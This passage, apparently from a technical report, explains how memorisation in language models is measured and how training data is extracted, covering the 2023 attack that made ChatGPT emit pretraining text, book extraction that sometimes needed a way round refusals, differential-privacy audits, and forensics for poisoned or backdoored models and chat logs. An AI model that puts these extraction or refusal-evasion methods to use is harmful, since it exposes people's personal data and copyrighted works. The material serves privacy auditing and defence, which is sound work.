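Suppose the canary is a four-digit code, which has 10,000 possible values. If the model learned nothing about it, the code will rank around 5,000th on average, for an exposure of about 1. If it ranks tenth, the exposure is about 10, and someone who tried codes in the model's order would find it on the tenth attempt. Each extra point of exposure halves the number of guesses needed. The maximum exposure here is 13.3, which occurs when the code ranks first.

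In one experiment, Carlini and colleagues planted a sentence containing a random nine-digit number in a small collection of financial news. Of the billion possible numbers, the trained model gave the planted one the highest probability, so its exposure was about 30, the maximum. An ordinary user might still never have seen it, because the model's most likely next digit after "The random number is" was 0, and the planted number began with 2. Someone who can read the model's probabilities can find a secret with high exposure, even if the model doesn't output it in ordinary use.

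This sensitivity can be an advantage. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) uses exposure to test fine-tuned models because it can reveal a slight rise in a canary's probability even when the model never generates it. Exposure scores are comparable only between tests with the same number of possible values, since a canary ranked first out of 10,000 scores 13.3 and one ranked first out of a billion scores 30.

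Carlini and colleagues also tested Smart Compose, the Google feature that suggests how to finish a sentence in an email. Google trained its model on the emails of millions of users. Canaries that appeared about once in a billion word sequences left no measurable trace, and even 10,000 copies of a canary raised its exposure only to about 10. A developer can use such results before release to limit how often a rare phrase may occur in the training data, although exposure doesn't measure how many people a leak would affect.

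### With and without the true beginning

The usual way to count memorised text is to take a 100-token passage from the training data, give the model the first 50 tokens and check whether it produces the next 50 exactly. Testers normally set the model to choose the most likely token at each step, so repeating the test gives the same result. Many language models reproduce about 1% of their training data this way, according to *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023).

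An outsider usually doesn't have the first 50 tokens. To measure what an outsider could obtain without them, Nasr and colleagues prompted the open model GPT-Neo 6B with short snippets of Wikipedia, generated several hundred billion tokens, and searched the model's public training corpus for exact matches of at least 50 tokens. They then compared the two measures on the same 16,647 passages.

| | Obtained without the true beginning | Not obtained without it |
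|---|---|---|
| Reproduced from the true beginning | 1,799 | 3,211 |
| Not reproduced from it | 618 | 11,019 |

The model leaked 5,010 of these passages by the usual test and 2,417 by the outsider's test. Neither count includes the other, because the outsider's method also found 618 passages that the usual test missed. (These passages can't represent the whole corpus, since 30% of them passed a test that only about 1% of training data normally passes.)

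The relevant count depends on who might attack. A former colleague may know how an old email begins, while a stranger has to take whatever the model produces.

### The chance of recovery within n attempts

Chat services usually pick tokens partly at random, so a second attempt at the same prompt may succeed where the first failed. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, therefore count passages by how many attempts they take. Let q be the probability that one attempt produces the exact passage. The chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, so reaching a chance of p takes

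n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)

attempts. A tester who can read the model's token probabilities doesn't have to make those attempts, because q is the product of the probabilities of the passage's tokens. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies the same formula to models that don't generate text strictly from left to right.

One passage in Hayes and colleagues' study had a q of 16.2%, but the usual test missed it because the correct token was the second most likely at one position. By the formula, four attempts give a slightly better than even chance of recovering the passage, and 14 give a chance of more than 90%.

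The table shows results for one model, Pythia 2.8B, on 10,000 passages from its training data, all taken from the emails of the energy company Enron. The tester gave the model the true beginning of each passage.

| What counts as recovered | Share | Passages |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match when the model always picks the likeliest token | 1.3% | 130 |
| At least a 90% chance of a match within 500,000 attempts | 4.4% | 440 |
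| Any chance of a match, with unlimited attempts | 9.04% | 904 |

The last figure has an upper limit because the model sampled only from the 40 most likely tokens at each step, so it could never produce a passage that required a token outside those 40.

With fewer attempts, the share of passages counted as recoverable can fall below the usual test's. If a passage counts only when it has at least an even chance of being recovered, the share doesn't reach 1.3% until after 17 attempts. Limiting repeated requests may therefore protect people, although an attacker who can check guesses elsewhere, as with card numbers, needs only one success.

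With so many attempts, the model might also produce an email by luck. Hayes and colleagues tested this with 10,000 emails from another collection the model had not seen. Only 0.3% of these had a 90% chance of appearing within 500,000 attempts, compared with 4.4% of the training emails, so most of the recovered text was memorised.

### The 2023 extraction from ChatGPT

Nasr and colleagues also attacked gpt-3.5-turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT. In ordinary use it seemed unusually private, because only 0.02% of the tokens it generated belonged to passages the researchers could match to web text. They found a kind of prompt that made the model stop answering like a chatbot and produce text resembling its pretraining data. For $200 they recovered more than 10,000 distinct memorised passages, including paragraphs from novels, a bitcoin address and the personal details of dozens of people. They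 reported the flaw to OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing. The attack didn't work on the other commercial models they tried.

OpenAI had not published the training data, so the researchers looked for matches in a nine-terabyte collection of four public corpora. They built a sorted index of the collection, like the one infini-gram uses, and counted a passage only if at least 50 consecutive tokens matched. They chose that length after checking the collection for overlaps with news articles written later. Apart from quotations, they found none longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that figure to be safe.

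This rule produces few false matches but misses any memorised text that isn't in the collection. The researchers searched the web by hand for 494 of the outputs and found 150 of them, more than twice the 70 they had found using the index.

In a follow-up test, they took the 1,000 longest passages they had extracted and gave the chat model the true beginning of each. It completed only 3.5% of them, while a closely related OpenAI model that was not tuned for conversation completed 75%. The attack had already shown that the chat model could reproduce all of these passages, but the usual test would have suggested to developers that it leaked almost nothing.

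### Estimating the total from repeated finds

The researchers wanted to know how much more they could have recovered with a larger budget. Ecologists have a similar problem when they estimate how many fish live in a lake. If they mark and return 100 fish, then later catch 80 and find that 20 are marked, they can assume that about a quarter of all the fish are marked and estimate a total of 400.

This method works only if every fish is equally easy to catch, but models produce some passages far more often than others. Suppose a model has memorised 1,000 passages, and each session yields the same 20 plus a random 80 of the other 980. Two sessions will have about 26 or 27 passages in common, so the fish formula will give a total of about 380 instead of 1,000.

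Good–Turing estimation uses the number of passages seen exactly once to estimate the probability that the next find will be new. If 100 finds consist of 60 passages seen once, 10 seen twice and 5 seen four times, that probability is estimated at 60%. To look further ahead, the software simulates the next find, updates the counts and repeats the calculation. As repeats become more common, the predicted total number of new passages levels off.

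The method still underestimates the total when it starts from too few leaked sequences. Given one billion tokens of output from GPT-Neo 6B, it predicted a total of about 3.6 million distinct 50-token sequences, but Nasr and colleagues found more than 30 million when they generated 500 times as much text.

For ChatGPT, the method gave a minimum of 1.5 million sequences. The model had produced over 93% of the recovered passages only once, which left too few repeats to estimate a limit well. The researchers preferred to assume that new passages would keep accumulating much as they had for GPT-Neo 6B, which suggested hundreds of millions of sequences, or about a gigabyte of text.

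The two estimates differ by a factor of more than 100. A breach report could fairly list the 10,000 passages as confirmed and the 1.5 million sequences as a cautious extrapolation, but the gigabyte estimate depends on an assumption about a different model, and none of these figures is a count of the people affected.

### Books and personal data

More recent work has focused on books. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) calculates q for passages from books and counts a passage as extracted if q is above a threshold. The results depend heavily on that threshold. If a model gives each token of a 50-token passage a probability of 90%, q is about 0.5%, so the passage counts as extracted at a threshold of 0.1% but not at 1%. The same research group got Llama 3.1 70B to generate whole books almost word for word from a short opening.

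Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested commercial models between mid-August and mid-September 2025. They gave each model the opening words of a book and then repeatedly asked it to continue. They counted only blocks of output with at least 100 words matching the original, allowing small differences. The table gives their results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

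| Model | Share of book recovered | Cost of the continuation requests | Needed a way round refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | $119.97 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | $2.44 | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | $8.16 | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | $1.37 | Yes |

These figures can't be used to rank the models, because the settings differed and each row is a single run. They are also near the top of the range of results. Ahmed and colleagues mostly chose books that Llama was known to have memorised, and most of their other attempts recovered no more than 10% of the text. As a control, they tried a novel published after all four models' training cutoffs, and extraction failed at the first step every time. Developers have since released newer models, which may leak more or less than these percentages suggest.

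How easily a model leaks famous novels is a poor guide to how easily it leaks personal data, because the web contains many copies of the novels. Hayes and colleagues found that telephone numbers were easier to recover if they occurred more often in the training data. An address that appeared on one page should therefore be much harder to extract than a chapter of *Harry Potter*, though extracting the address may do more harm.

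The most detailed public figures on personal data leaked by a commercial model still seem to come from the 2023 attack on ChatGPT. Nasr and colleagues checked 15,000 outputs for contact details and other personal information. They found memorised personal information in 16.9% of them, or about 2,500, but describe the people involved only as "dozens". Counting each of those outputs as a separate victim could therefore overstate the breach many times over.

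The researchers checked the outputs that appeared to contain personal information against their web collection and could confirm 85.8% of them. The model either invented the rest or reproduced real details missing from the collection, and telling which would require the developer's training data.

### Auditing a privacy guarantee

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can change a trained model. Developers usually provide it by capping each example's effect on the weights during training and adding random noise. Formally, for any two training sets that differ in one record, and for any outcome,

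P(outcome with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome without it) + δ

A smaller ε means stronger protection. δ is a small extra allowance, such as 0.00001, that lets the probability exceed the main limit slightly.

Suppose the outcome is that a membership test flags the record. Its probability is the TPR if the model trained on the record and the FPR if it did not. Substituting these and rearranging gives

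ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

A successful attack therefore sets a lower bound on ε. For an attack that is better at ruling records out, the inequalities in *UniAud* (2025) give a second lower bound, ε ≥ ln((1 − FPR − δ) / (1 − TPR)).

Suppose an auditor trains 1,000 models with a canary and 1,000 without it. The test flags 400 of the first group and none of the second. The observed FPR is zero, which would make ε infinite, but 1,000 trials can't rule out rare false alarms. If the true rate were 0.3%, the auditor would still see no false alarms about 5% of the time. So the results show, with 95% confidence, only that the FPR is below about 0.3%.

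Auditors therefore use confidence limits instead of the observed rates, as *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) explains. In this example, the TPR is at least about 37.4% and the FPR at most about 0.3%, so ε is at least ln(0.374/0.003), or about 4.8. Each limit has 95% confidence, so this lower bound on ε has at least 90% confidence. If the developer had advertised an ε of 3, its proof or software would probably contain a mistake. The audit would be consistent with an advertised ε of 8 but would not confirm it.

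The number of trials limits what an audit can find. Even a test that flagged all 1,000 models in the first group and none in the second would show only that ε is at least 5.8. Showing that ε is at least 10 would take about 66,000 models in each group.

#### One training run

Training thousands of large models for an audit is impractical, so *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) replaces the separate models with many canaries in a single model. The auditor creates, say, 1,000 canaries and flips a coin for each to decide whether to add it to the training data. After training, the auditor uses the model's behaviour to guess which canaries were included, and can skip any that are unclear.

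If δ is zero, differential privacy limits the chance of guessing one coin flip correctly to e^ε/(1 + e^ε), which is 50% when ε is 0 and about 88% when ε is 2. Suppose the auditor guesses on 100 canaries and gets 95 right. With 95% confidence, the underlying success rate is at least 89.8%, so ε is at least about 2.2. The guesses all depend on the same model rather than on separate experiments, but Steinke and colleagues proved that they still give a valid bound.

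Auditing with one run often gives a weaker bound. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) explains that an audit with many runs can get arbitrarily close to the true ε if the auditor chooses the right training sets, whereas single-run audits of some algorithms seem to stay below it. The bound also depends on the attack. *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) reports that a stronger membership test raised the lower bound by up to three times in some cases. The privacy guarantee had not become worse, so the earlier, lower figures were not evidence of better privacy.

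#### What audits and proofs establish

The leakage that an attack measures is a lower bound, because somebody may find a better attack. A proof gives an upper bound because it covers every possible attack, including those nobody has invented yet, but it applies only if the software did what the proof assumes.

After an attack, investigators can state in a breach report that a particular method recovered at least a certain number of passages in a certain number of attempts, but not that the remaining records are safe. With a valid proof of differential privacy, they can state a limit on the risk to each record. If δ is zero and someone initially thinks there is a 1% chance that a record was in the training data, no attack on a model with an ε of 1 can raise that estimate above about 2.7%. With an ε of 8, the limit is about 97%, which is hardly any protection against membership inference.

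An ε of 8 could still protect a random secret. A model trained without the record containing a particular random nine-digit number has about a one-in-a-billion chance of producing that number in one attempt. If the model is trained with the record, the guarantee limits the probability to at most e⁸ times that, or about three in a million, plus δ. But if the secret appears in 20 records and the guarantee covers only one record at a time, ε for the whole group can be 20 times as large, which makes the limit useless.

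### When a model counts as anonymous

The EDPB's Opinion 28/2024 addresses similar questions. The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous information, so developers may want to claim that their model's weights are anonymous. The EDPB accepts this claim only if the likelihood of extracting personal data about people in the training data directly from the model and the likelihood of obtaining it through queries are both insignificant. The assessment has to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, taking into account the cost and time they require.

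The test applies to "any data subject", so a low average rate is not enough. If Pythia's emails count as personal data, a developer couldn't defend a 1.3% leak by saying that the other 98.7% of the passages stayed hidden. The EDPB also expressly includes probabilistic extraction and data obtained by accident, so a developer that tried each prompt only once would have a weak case, especially where thousands of attempts cost only a few dollars. The Opinion doesn't set a numerical limit for "insignificant".

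Passing a test is evidence only that a model resists the attacks the test covered, as the EDPB also points out. An audit can't give an upper bound on leakage for the same reason. The EDPB lists differential privacy among the techniques that regulators should consider, but doesn't treat a model as anonymous just because it uses differential privacy. Regulators may also expect more testing of a public model than of one that only employees can use.

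Ideally, the developer's documentation should show regulators who tested the model, when and how they tested it, the results, and how likely re-identification is with current methods. If a regulator can't confirm from these records that the developer took effective measures, it may find that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance. A finding that the model isn't anonymous does not by itself determine whether the developer must report a breach.

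### Searching past logs for actual disclosures

These measures all concern what a model could disclose, but a developer that has kept its API logs can also look for what the model has already disclosed by matching the stored answers against the training data. Nasr and colleagues did this with ChatGPT's outputs, using web text as a substitute for the training data, which the developer could search directly. The logs would also show which accounts received each passage, though if an account belongs to a relay, the developer may not be able to tell who read it.

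A rule that requires 50 matching tokens would miss most telephone numbers and passwords, so the developer has to search for those separately. Short matches can be coincidences. If the corpus contains a million of the billion possible nine-digit numbers, and the model invents a random one in each of a million answers, about 1,000 of them will match by chance. A match is much more convincing if the right person's name appears next to it. As with verbatim reproduction, the investigator has to rule out the prompt and web search as sources.

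Even a careful search of the logs gives only a minimum count of disclosures, because a model can translate a record or spell out its digits, and the developer may have deleted some of the logs. If the developer kept the prompts but not the answers, it can estimate the number of disclosures from the model's probabilities. If 200 stored prompts each had a 1.5% chance of producing a certain person's address, the expected number of disclosures is three, and the chance of at least one is about 95%. This calculation requires the same model version and randomness settings that the service used at the time.

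If the developer has published the weights, people can run the model on their own computers, and the developer has no record of what they do with it. The developer can estimate what training data users could have extracted, but cannot find out which data they actually extracted.

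## Why machine-learning forensics lags traditional digital forensics

When police seize a laptop, an examiner copies its disk, verifies that the copy is exact, and searches it for files that record what someone did. A second examiner with the same copy can repeat every step. Investigators of poisoned or copied models can seldom do all of this. Some obstacles are technical, and others come from which records developers keep and who may read them.

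### How examiners handle ordinary digital evidence

*Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques into Incident Response* (Kent, Chevalier and colleagues, 2006), from the US standards institute NIST, divides digital forensics into four phases. Investigators collect data, examine it for items of interest, analyse those items to answer the questions that prompted the investigation, and report how they reached their findings. Throughout, they must preserve the integrity of the data and keep a strict chain of custody, a record of everyone who handled the evidence.

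The international standard ISO/IEC 27037 (ISO/IEC, 2012) covers the early part of this process in more detail. It explains how to identify, collect, acquire and preserve digital evidence, partly so that countries can exchange it. The European edition (ISO/IEC, 2016) includes annexes on the skills needed by the first person to handle the evidence and the minimum paperwork for transferring it. The standard also expects work to be repeatable (the same procedure and tools give the same result) and reproducible (different tools also give that result).

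Digital forensic examiners rely largely on hashes to show that evidence is intact. The examiner copies the disk through a device that blocks writing to the original, then calculates a hash of the original and of the copy. If they match, the copy is exact, and anyone can recalculate the hash years later to check it again. Under US Federal Rule of Evidence 902(14), a qualified person can certify the match in writing, so normally nobody has to testify just to authenticate the copy.

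In traditional digital forensics, the evidence is usually in a particular place. If someone installed a program that records keystrokes, the examiner can find the file, when it was created, the setting that starts it at login and perhaps a log of what it sent. Deleting the file stops the recording. The tools are also fairly well tested. NIST runs disk-copying and file-recovery software on data with known contents and publishes the failures. This is often more useful than publishing an error rate because a bug tends to recur under the same conditions.

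### Hashing a model

Hashing a file of weights is as easy as hashing a disk image. The hash can show that the weights an expert tested are the ones the developer handed over, but not how training produced them. A mismatch can also be harmless. If a developer rounds the weights from 16 bits to 8 to save memory, the hash changes entirely, but the model gives nearly the same answers.

Each training step adjusts a large share of a model's weights, and later steps adjust them again, so the effect of a poisoned example is spread across the model and mixed with the effects of everything else. An investigator can't point to it in the model file, as they could point to a keystroke recorder in a malicious program, and has to infer the cause with a traceback method.

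Staeves and colleagues list 20 combinations of a question about AI systems and the evidence that bears on it, and judge whether investigators can answer each question with established techniques. These techniques can show, for example, where a dataset came from, whether someone replaced a model during deployment, and what a user typed. Finding malicious changes in a large dataset requires better automated anomaly detection than now exists. Staeves and colleagues conclude that investigators need new techniques for 11 of the 20 combinations, including the effect of training data on a model and whether a model is stolen.

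By contrast, none of the 20 requires a new technique for obtaining the evidence, because an AI system is a computer program and leaves files and logs in the usual places. The difficulty is mostly in analyzing the evidence, and it is greatest for evidence close to the model. Staeves and colleagues advise investigators to begin with audit results, version histories and other ordinary documents, and to examine the model itself only as a last resort.

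The classification is a matter of judgment, and it seems too pessimistic about memorised content. It puts such content among the questions that need new techniques because nobody can yet read it out of a model's internal workings. But an investigator who gets the model to reproduce a long, distinctive passage doesn't need to know how the weights store it to show that the model memorised it.

### Repeating an analysis

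Failing to reproduce a model's bad answer is weak evidence that the model never gave it. Even with the random seed fixed, the answer may depend on a retrieval database that someone has since edited or on which version of the model received the request.

Retraining is even harder to repeat exactly. Computers round the result of each calculation, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, because the first sum is rounded to 100,000,000. Doing the subtraction first gives 1. Graphics processors split long sums among thousands of units and may combine the parts in a different order each time. Over many training steps, these differences can grow and produce different weights.

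A forensic finding can be repeatable without bit-identical weights. Suppose an investigator retrains a model 20 times with the suspect examples and 20 times without them, and the backdoor appears in 19 runs of the first group and none of the second. If the examples made no difference, a split this one-sided would occur by chance about once in 6.6 billion such experiments. Another investigator who repeated the experiment should get a similar split, even if all 40 models have different hashes.

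Cost is a more serious problem. At the prices estimated earlier, 40 runs would cost about $1.4 million for the model with 13 billion weights and $2.4 billion for the one with 520 billion. The investigator also needs the exact data, its order, the training settings and the software versions. The developer may have deleted some of these after training because it saw no further use for them.

### Error rates from staged attacks

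Researchers have published many error rates for tracing poisoned data and detecting model extraction, but nearly all come from attacks they staged themselves. Staging an attack lets them know exactly which examples are poisoned. But few organisations have publicly confirmed a poisoning, so nobody knows how closely staged attacks resemble real ones. Two traceback methods lost precision on unbalanced data, which suggests that differences between staged and real attacks could matter a good deal.

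Independent blind testing of forensic tools would help. In TrojAI, a programme run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, NIST tested backdoor detectors on models that the detectors' developers had not seen. A similar trial of traceback would measure both the examiners' and the software's errors. Examiners would receive a mixture of poisoned models, models with accidental labelling errors and models that were simply bad, without being told which was which.

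Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, find that AI forensics lacks standards, tools and trained investigators comparable to those for disks and computer memory. *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (2026) observes that most work combining AI and forensics uses AI to help investigators sort through evidence, and treats it as a trusted assistant rather than as something to investigate.

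### Evidence that disappears and evidence out of reach

Traditional examiners collect the shortest-lived evidence first, starting with the computer's memory. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose a similar order for AI systems. The table lists the main items from shortest-lived to most durable.

| Evidence | When it is lost | Who can usually get it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's internal calculations, in processor memory | During a request or soon after | Almost nobody, unless someone set up recording beforehand |
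| The full prompt, including hidden instructions and retrieved passages | When the request ends, unless the service logs it | Company running the service |
| Logs of prompts and answers | When the retention period ends | Company running the service, model provider |
| Retrieval database | At the next edit | Company running the service |
| Weights and checkpoints | When the developer deletes them | Model provider |
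| Training data and its history | When the developer deletes them | Original developer |

The evidence that best explains a failure is often at the bottom of the table, among the items that the people harmed can't access. Staeves and colleagues found that existing techniques can obtain nearly all the evidence, but those techniques only help people who have a right to it.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate the problem with an invented case. A financial firm uses another company's language model as an assistant, and over several weeks the assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The model provider traces the behaviour to poisoned fine-tuning examples. The firm can't see those examples, but it can show from its records that a suspicious page in its retrieval database does not by itself reproduce the behaviour. The regulator has only transcripts and a version number,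 and by the time it investigates, the provider has updated the model.

They grade the provider's finding as high confidence and the regulator's as low. That ranking is reasonable given the difference in access, but the provider's finding depends on traceback, which they describe as an indicator, not automatic proof. The provider may also prefer to blame a supplier's poisoned dataset rather than its own carelessness, so someone else should check the work when those are the possible explanations.

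A regulator investigating a model's answer may not have access to the version that produced it, whereas an examiner who seizes a laptop keeps a copy that can't change. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped record linking an answer to the model version, settings and retrieved documents that produced it. For example, the provider could sign each answer together with a hash of the model's weights. The regulator could then demand that the provider preserve or produce that version, though a dishonest provider could still sign the hash of a different one.

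### The fight over ChatGPT's logs

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 over the use of its articles to train their models. The case is about copyright, but much of it has been a dispute over which past conversations still exist and who may search them. Any investigator of a leak, a backdoor or an extraction campaign would face the same questions.

OpenAI normally removes chats from its systems within about 30 days of a user deleting them. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company, as part of a lawsuit, to keep output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI objected that this overrode the choices of people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit. The requirement to keep new chats ended that September.

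The news organisations wanted 120 million of the preserved logs, according to Jones Walker's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026), but accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. In October 2025 OpenAI proposed to search that sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works. Wang refused, because conversations without copied articles could still show whether ChatGPT competes with newspapers, which bears on OpenAI's fair use defence. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order on 5 January 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026). In his view, the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and a court order restricting use of the material adequately protected users' privacy.

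OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* describes further limits, including controls meant to stop the Times from copying irrelevant data. In March, Wang also ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million output logs that predate its filter against reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

#### What a sample of 20 million can show

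Jones Walker says the sample of 20 million logs is 0.5% of the total, but also says that OpenAI had preserved tens of billions. Both can't be right, since 20 million is 0.5% of 4 billion. A random sample of this size is very good for measuring how often common events happen. If one chat in 100,000 reproduced a news article, the sample would contain about 200 examples, give or take 14. If the sample contained none, the true rate would probably be below one in 6.7 million, which still allows up to 600 such chats in the full collection if the total is 4 billion.

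The 0.5% sample would be much less useful in a poisoning or extraction case. If an attacker had triggered a backdoor 50 times, the chance of finding at least one of those exchanges in the sample would be about 22%. An account that had sent 1,000 extraction prompts would contribute about five, and an investigator could not tell that they came from the same account if the identifying details were gone.

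Removing personal details can also make copied articles harder to find. A search for copies looks for long stretches of matching words, and each masked name breaks a stretch in two. A rule that requires 50 matching tokens in a row might then miss an article with a name in every sentence.

#### The sanctions motion

Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that on 9 July 2026 the news organisations asked the court to punish OpenAI for deleting chat logs and for concealing for two years that it had tools to search its training data and outputs for their work. They also say that OpenAI made the data it supplied unfit for analysis, according to Darth Sahara (2026), in *OpenAI оказалась под угрозой жёстких санкций из-за сокрытия улик*. In AsiaOne's *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026), a company spokesman calls the allegations "blatantly false"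 and accuses the Times of invading users' privacy.

One possible penalty would bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million chats in its defence. Moreno (2026) reports in *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* that the company urged the judge on 14 August to reject it, arguing that it had not violated a preservation order or misrepresented its ability to search. OpenAI's chronology of the case, which runs to 30 October, lists no ruling on the motion. In early November, the publishers were also still waiting for a ruling on summary judgment, Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

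These allegations remain unproven, but it is undisputed that the Times needed more than two years and several court orders to get a sample of the logs. It has spent over $28 million on lawsuits against AI companies, AsiaOne reports. A person whose address appeared in someone else's chat could not afford litigation on that scale.

### What a court asks of an expert

In US federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert testimony. The side calling the expert must show that it is more likely than not that

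- the expert's specialised knowledge will help the judge or jury
- the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data
- the principles and methods behind it are reliable
- the opinion reflects a reliable application of them to the case.

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court suggested judging a method by whether it can be and has been tested, whether it has passed peer review, its known or potential error rate, whether standards control its use, and whether specialists generally accept it. The list is flexible, so a method doesn't automatically fail if it falls short on one of these.

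An expert who used influence scores to blame a data supplier could point to peer-reviewed tests with published error rates. The other side would ask whether those tests used a similar model and dataset, who set the threshold, and whether the ranking stays the same when the calculation is repeated. The last two questions can't be settled by citing a paper about the method, because they concern how the expert applied it.

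Evidence from random canaries is easier to defend in court, because an expert could explain its false-positive rate to a jury in a few minutes. An outsider who used membership inference without canaries would have no such rate to report.

A proposed Rule 707 would hold machine output offered without an expert to the reliability requirements that Rule 702 imposes on human experts. If a company submitted its classifier's list of suspicious accounts this way, for example, the judge could admit the list only if it met those requirements. The proposal exempts simple scientific instruments, and it would make little difference in cases where both sides call experts anyway. The judiciary's rules committee opened it for comment from August 2025 to February 2026. Given the remaining stages, it could not take effect before December 2027.

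Courts may also want to know who paid for a test. OpenAI says the plaintiffs in the copyright litigation withdrew a key study in October 2026, after the company pointed out that their lawyers had funded it without disclosing it.

### Older forensic methods had weak foundations too

It would be unfair to hold machine-learning forensics to a standard that older forensic disciplines never met. In 2009 the US National Academies reviewed forensic science and concluded that only nuclear DNA analysis had been rigorously shown to link evidence to a specific person or source consistently and with a high degree of certainty. The review also found that digital examiners had no agreed certification and that their training varied widely.

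American courts had accepted fingerprint evidence for about a century before Ulery and colleagues published the first large study of examiners' accuracy in 2011. The 169 examiners wrongly matched 0.1% of the prints that came from different people and wrongly excluded 7.5% of those from the same person. It is therefore not unusual for a young forensic field to lack error rates, and it can measure them later. But this history is a poor argument for admitting new methods early, because people went to prison on untested methods in the meantime.

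The results of traditional digital forensics also depend on the examiner. Sunde and Dror (2021) gave 53 examiners the same evidence file but different background information about the case. The background information affected how many traces the examiners found, and even those given the same information often reached different conclusions.

A stronger objection is that investigators often don't need the immature methods to find out who did something, because they can use conventional evidence, handled in the conventional way. Anthropic's attributions in 2026 relied largely on payment methods, network addresses, timing and account metadata, which investigators of ordinary fraud also use. Login records were important in the ByteDance case, and copied files were important in the prosecution of Linwei Ding.

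However, that evidence can't establish what happened inside a model, so investigators still have to use the less mature methods when a case depends on causation.

### Signing data and models

To create a digital signature, a developer signs the hash of a file with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the file is unchanged and that the holder of the secret key signed it. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, released a tool for signing models in April 2025. In May 2025 the NSA, CISA and FBI, with agencies from allied countries, recommended signing training data and recording where it came from.

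If a developer signs the data after each stage of processing, an investigator can find the stage where an unauthorised change occurred. For example, if the poisoned labels are not in the signed file that the contractor delivered but are in the file used for training, the change happened at the developer.

Signing a dataset can't detect poison that was already in it. If a crawler collects 250 malicious pages and the developer signs the corpus, the signature proves only that those pages are authentic parts of the corpus. An attacker who steals the signing key can also sign an altered file.

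A developer can go further and commit to each document separately using a Merkle tree. The developer hashes every document, hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash remains. Publishing that final hash commits the developer to the contents of the corpus without revealing them. For a corpus the size of OLMo's, with 3.2 billion documents and 32-byte hashes, the document hashes occupy about 100 gigabytes. To prove later that a particular document was included, the developer would need to disclose only about 32 hashes, or one kilobyte.

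If the developer sorts the hashes first, it can also prove that a document was absent by showing the two neighbouring entries between which the document's hash would fall. This proof does not rule out near-copies, which have different hashes, or show that the developer trained on the corpus it committed to.

### Training transcripts and checkpoints

In 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a way to check a developer's account of how a model was trained. The developer keeps a transcript of training, which includes the data in order, the settings and code, and checkpoints saved at regular intervals. It also deposits a hash of the transcript, so that any later change to the record can be detected. A verifier picks a stretch between two checkpoints, repeats the training from the first one on the data listed for that stretch, and checks that the result is close to the second.

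Random checks can miss a small falsification. Suppose the transcript has 1,000 stretches and the developer falsified 10 of them. A verifier who repeats 50 at random does 5% of the original computation and has only about a 40% chance of checking a falsified stretch. An investigator who knows from the checkpoints when a backdoor appeared can do better by repeating only the training around that point, first as recorded and then without the suspect examples.

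Rounding differences make it harder to check a training record by repeating the run. The verifier has to allow some difference between the repeated result and the recorded one, which gives a dishonest developer room to cheat. Researchers have built false records that passed earlier checks of this kind. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh showed in 2024 that recording certain rounding decisions during training lets a different type of graphics processor reproduce the run exactly. They tested this on small models, including GPT-2.

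Storing checkpoints costs far less than retraining. With a common training method, a checkpoint from which training can restart takes about 14 bytes per weight, because it includes running averages used to set the size of each adjustment. For a model with 520 billion weights, that is about 7.3 terabytes, and 150 checkpoints would take 1.1 petabytes. At $20 per terabyte per month, storing them would cost about $22,000 a month, compared with roughly $60 million to train the model again. Traceback needs only the weights, which take about a seventh of the space.

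Developers may have other reasons not to keep checkpoints and training records. Each stored checkpoint is another copy of the model that a thief could take, and an old one may contain personal data that the developer has promised to remove. A complete training record would also be very useful to anyone suing the developer. After the dispute over ChatGPT's logs, a company could reasonably decide not to keep records that a court might order it to produce, at least until the law requires them or a lawsuit seems likely.

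### Rules and guidance for incidents

The EU AI Act will require some records. Dehghantanha and Homayoun cite Article 12, which requires high-risk systems to log events automatically in enough detail to reconstruct how they functioned, and Article 19, which covers keeping those logs. Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents. After an amendment in July 2026, the duties for high-risk systems start in December 2027 at the earliest.

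The logging duty will help investigators examine systems such as those that screen job applicants. It does not cover every general chatbot, and a log of a system in use doesn't record the order of its training data. Investigators of extraction or pretraining poisoning will therefore still depend largely on the records developers choose to keep.

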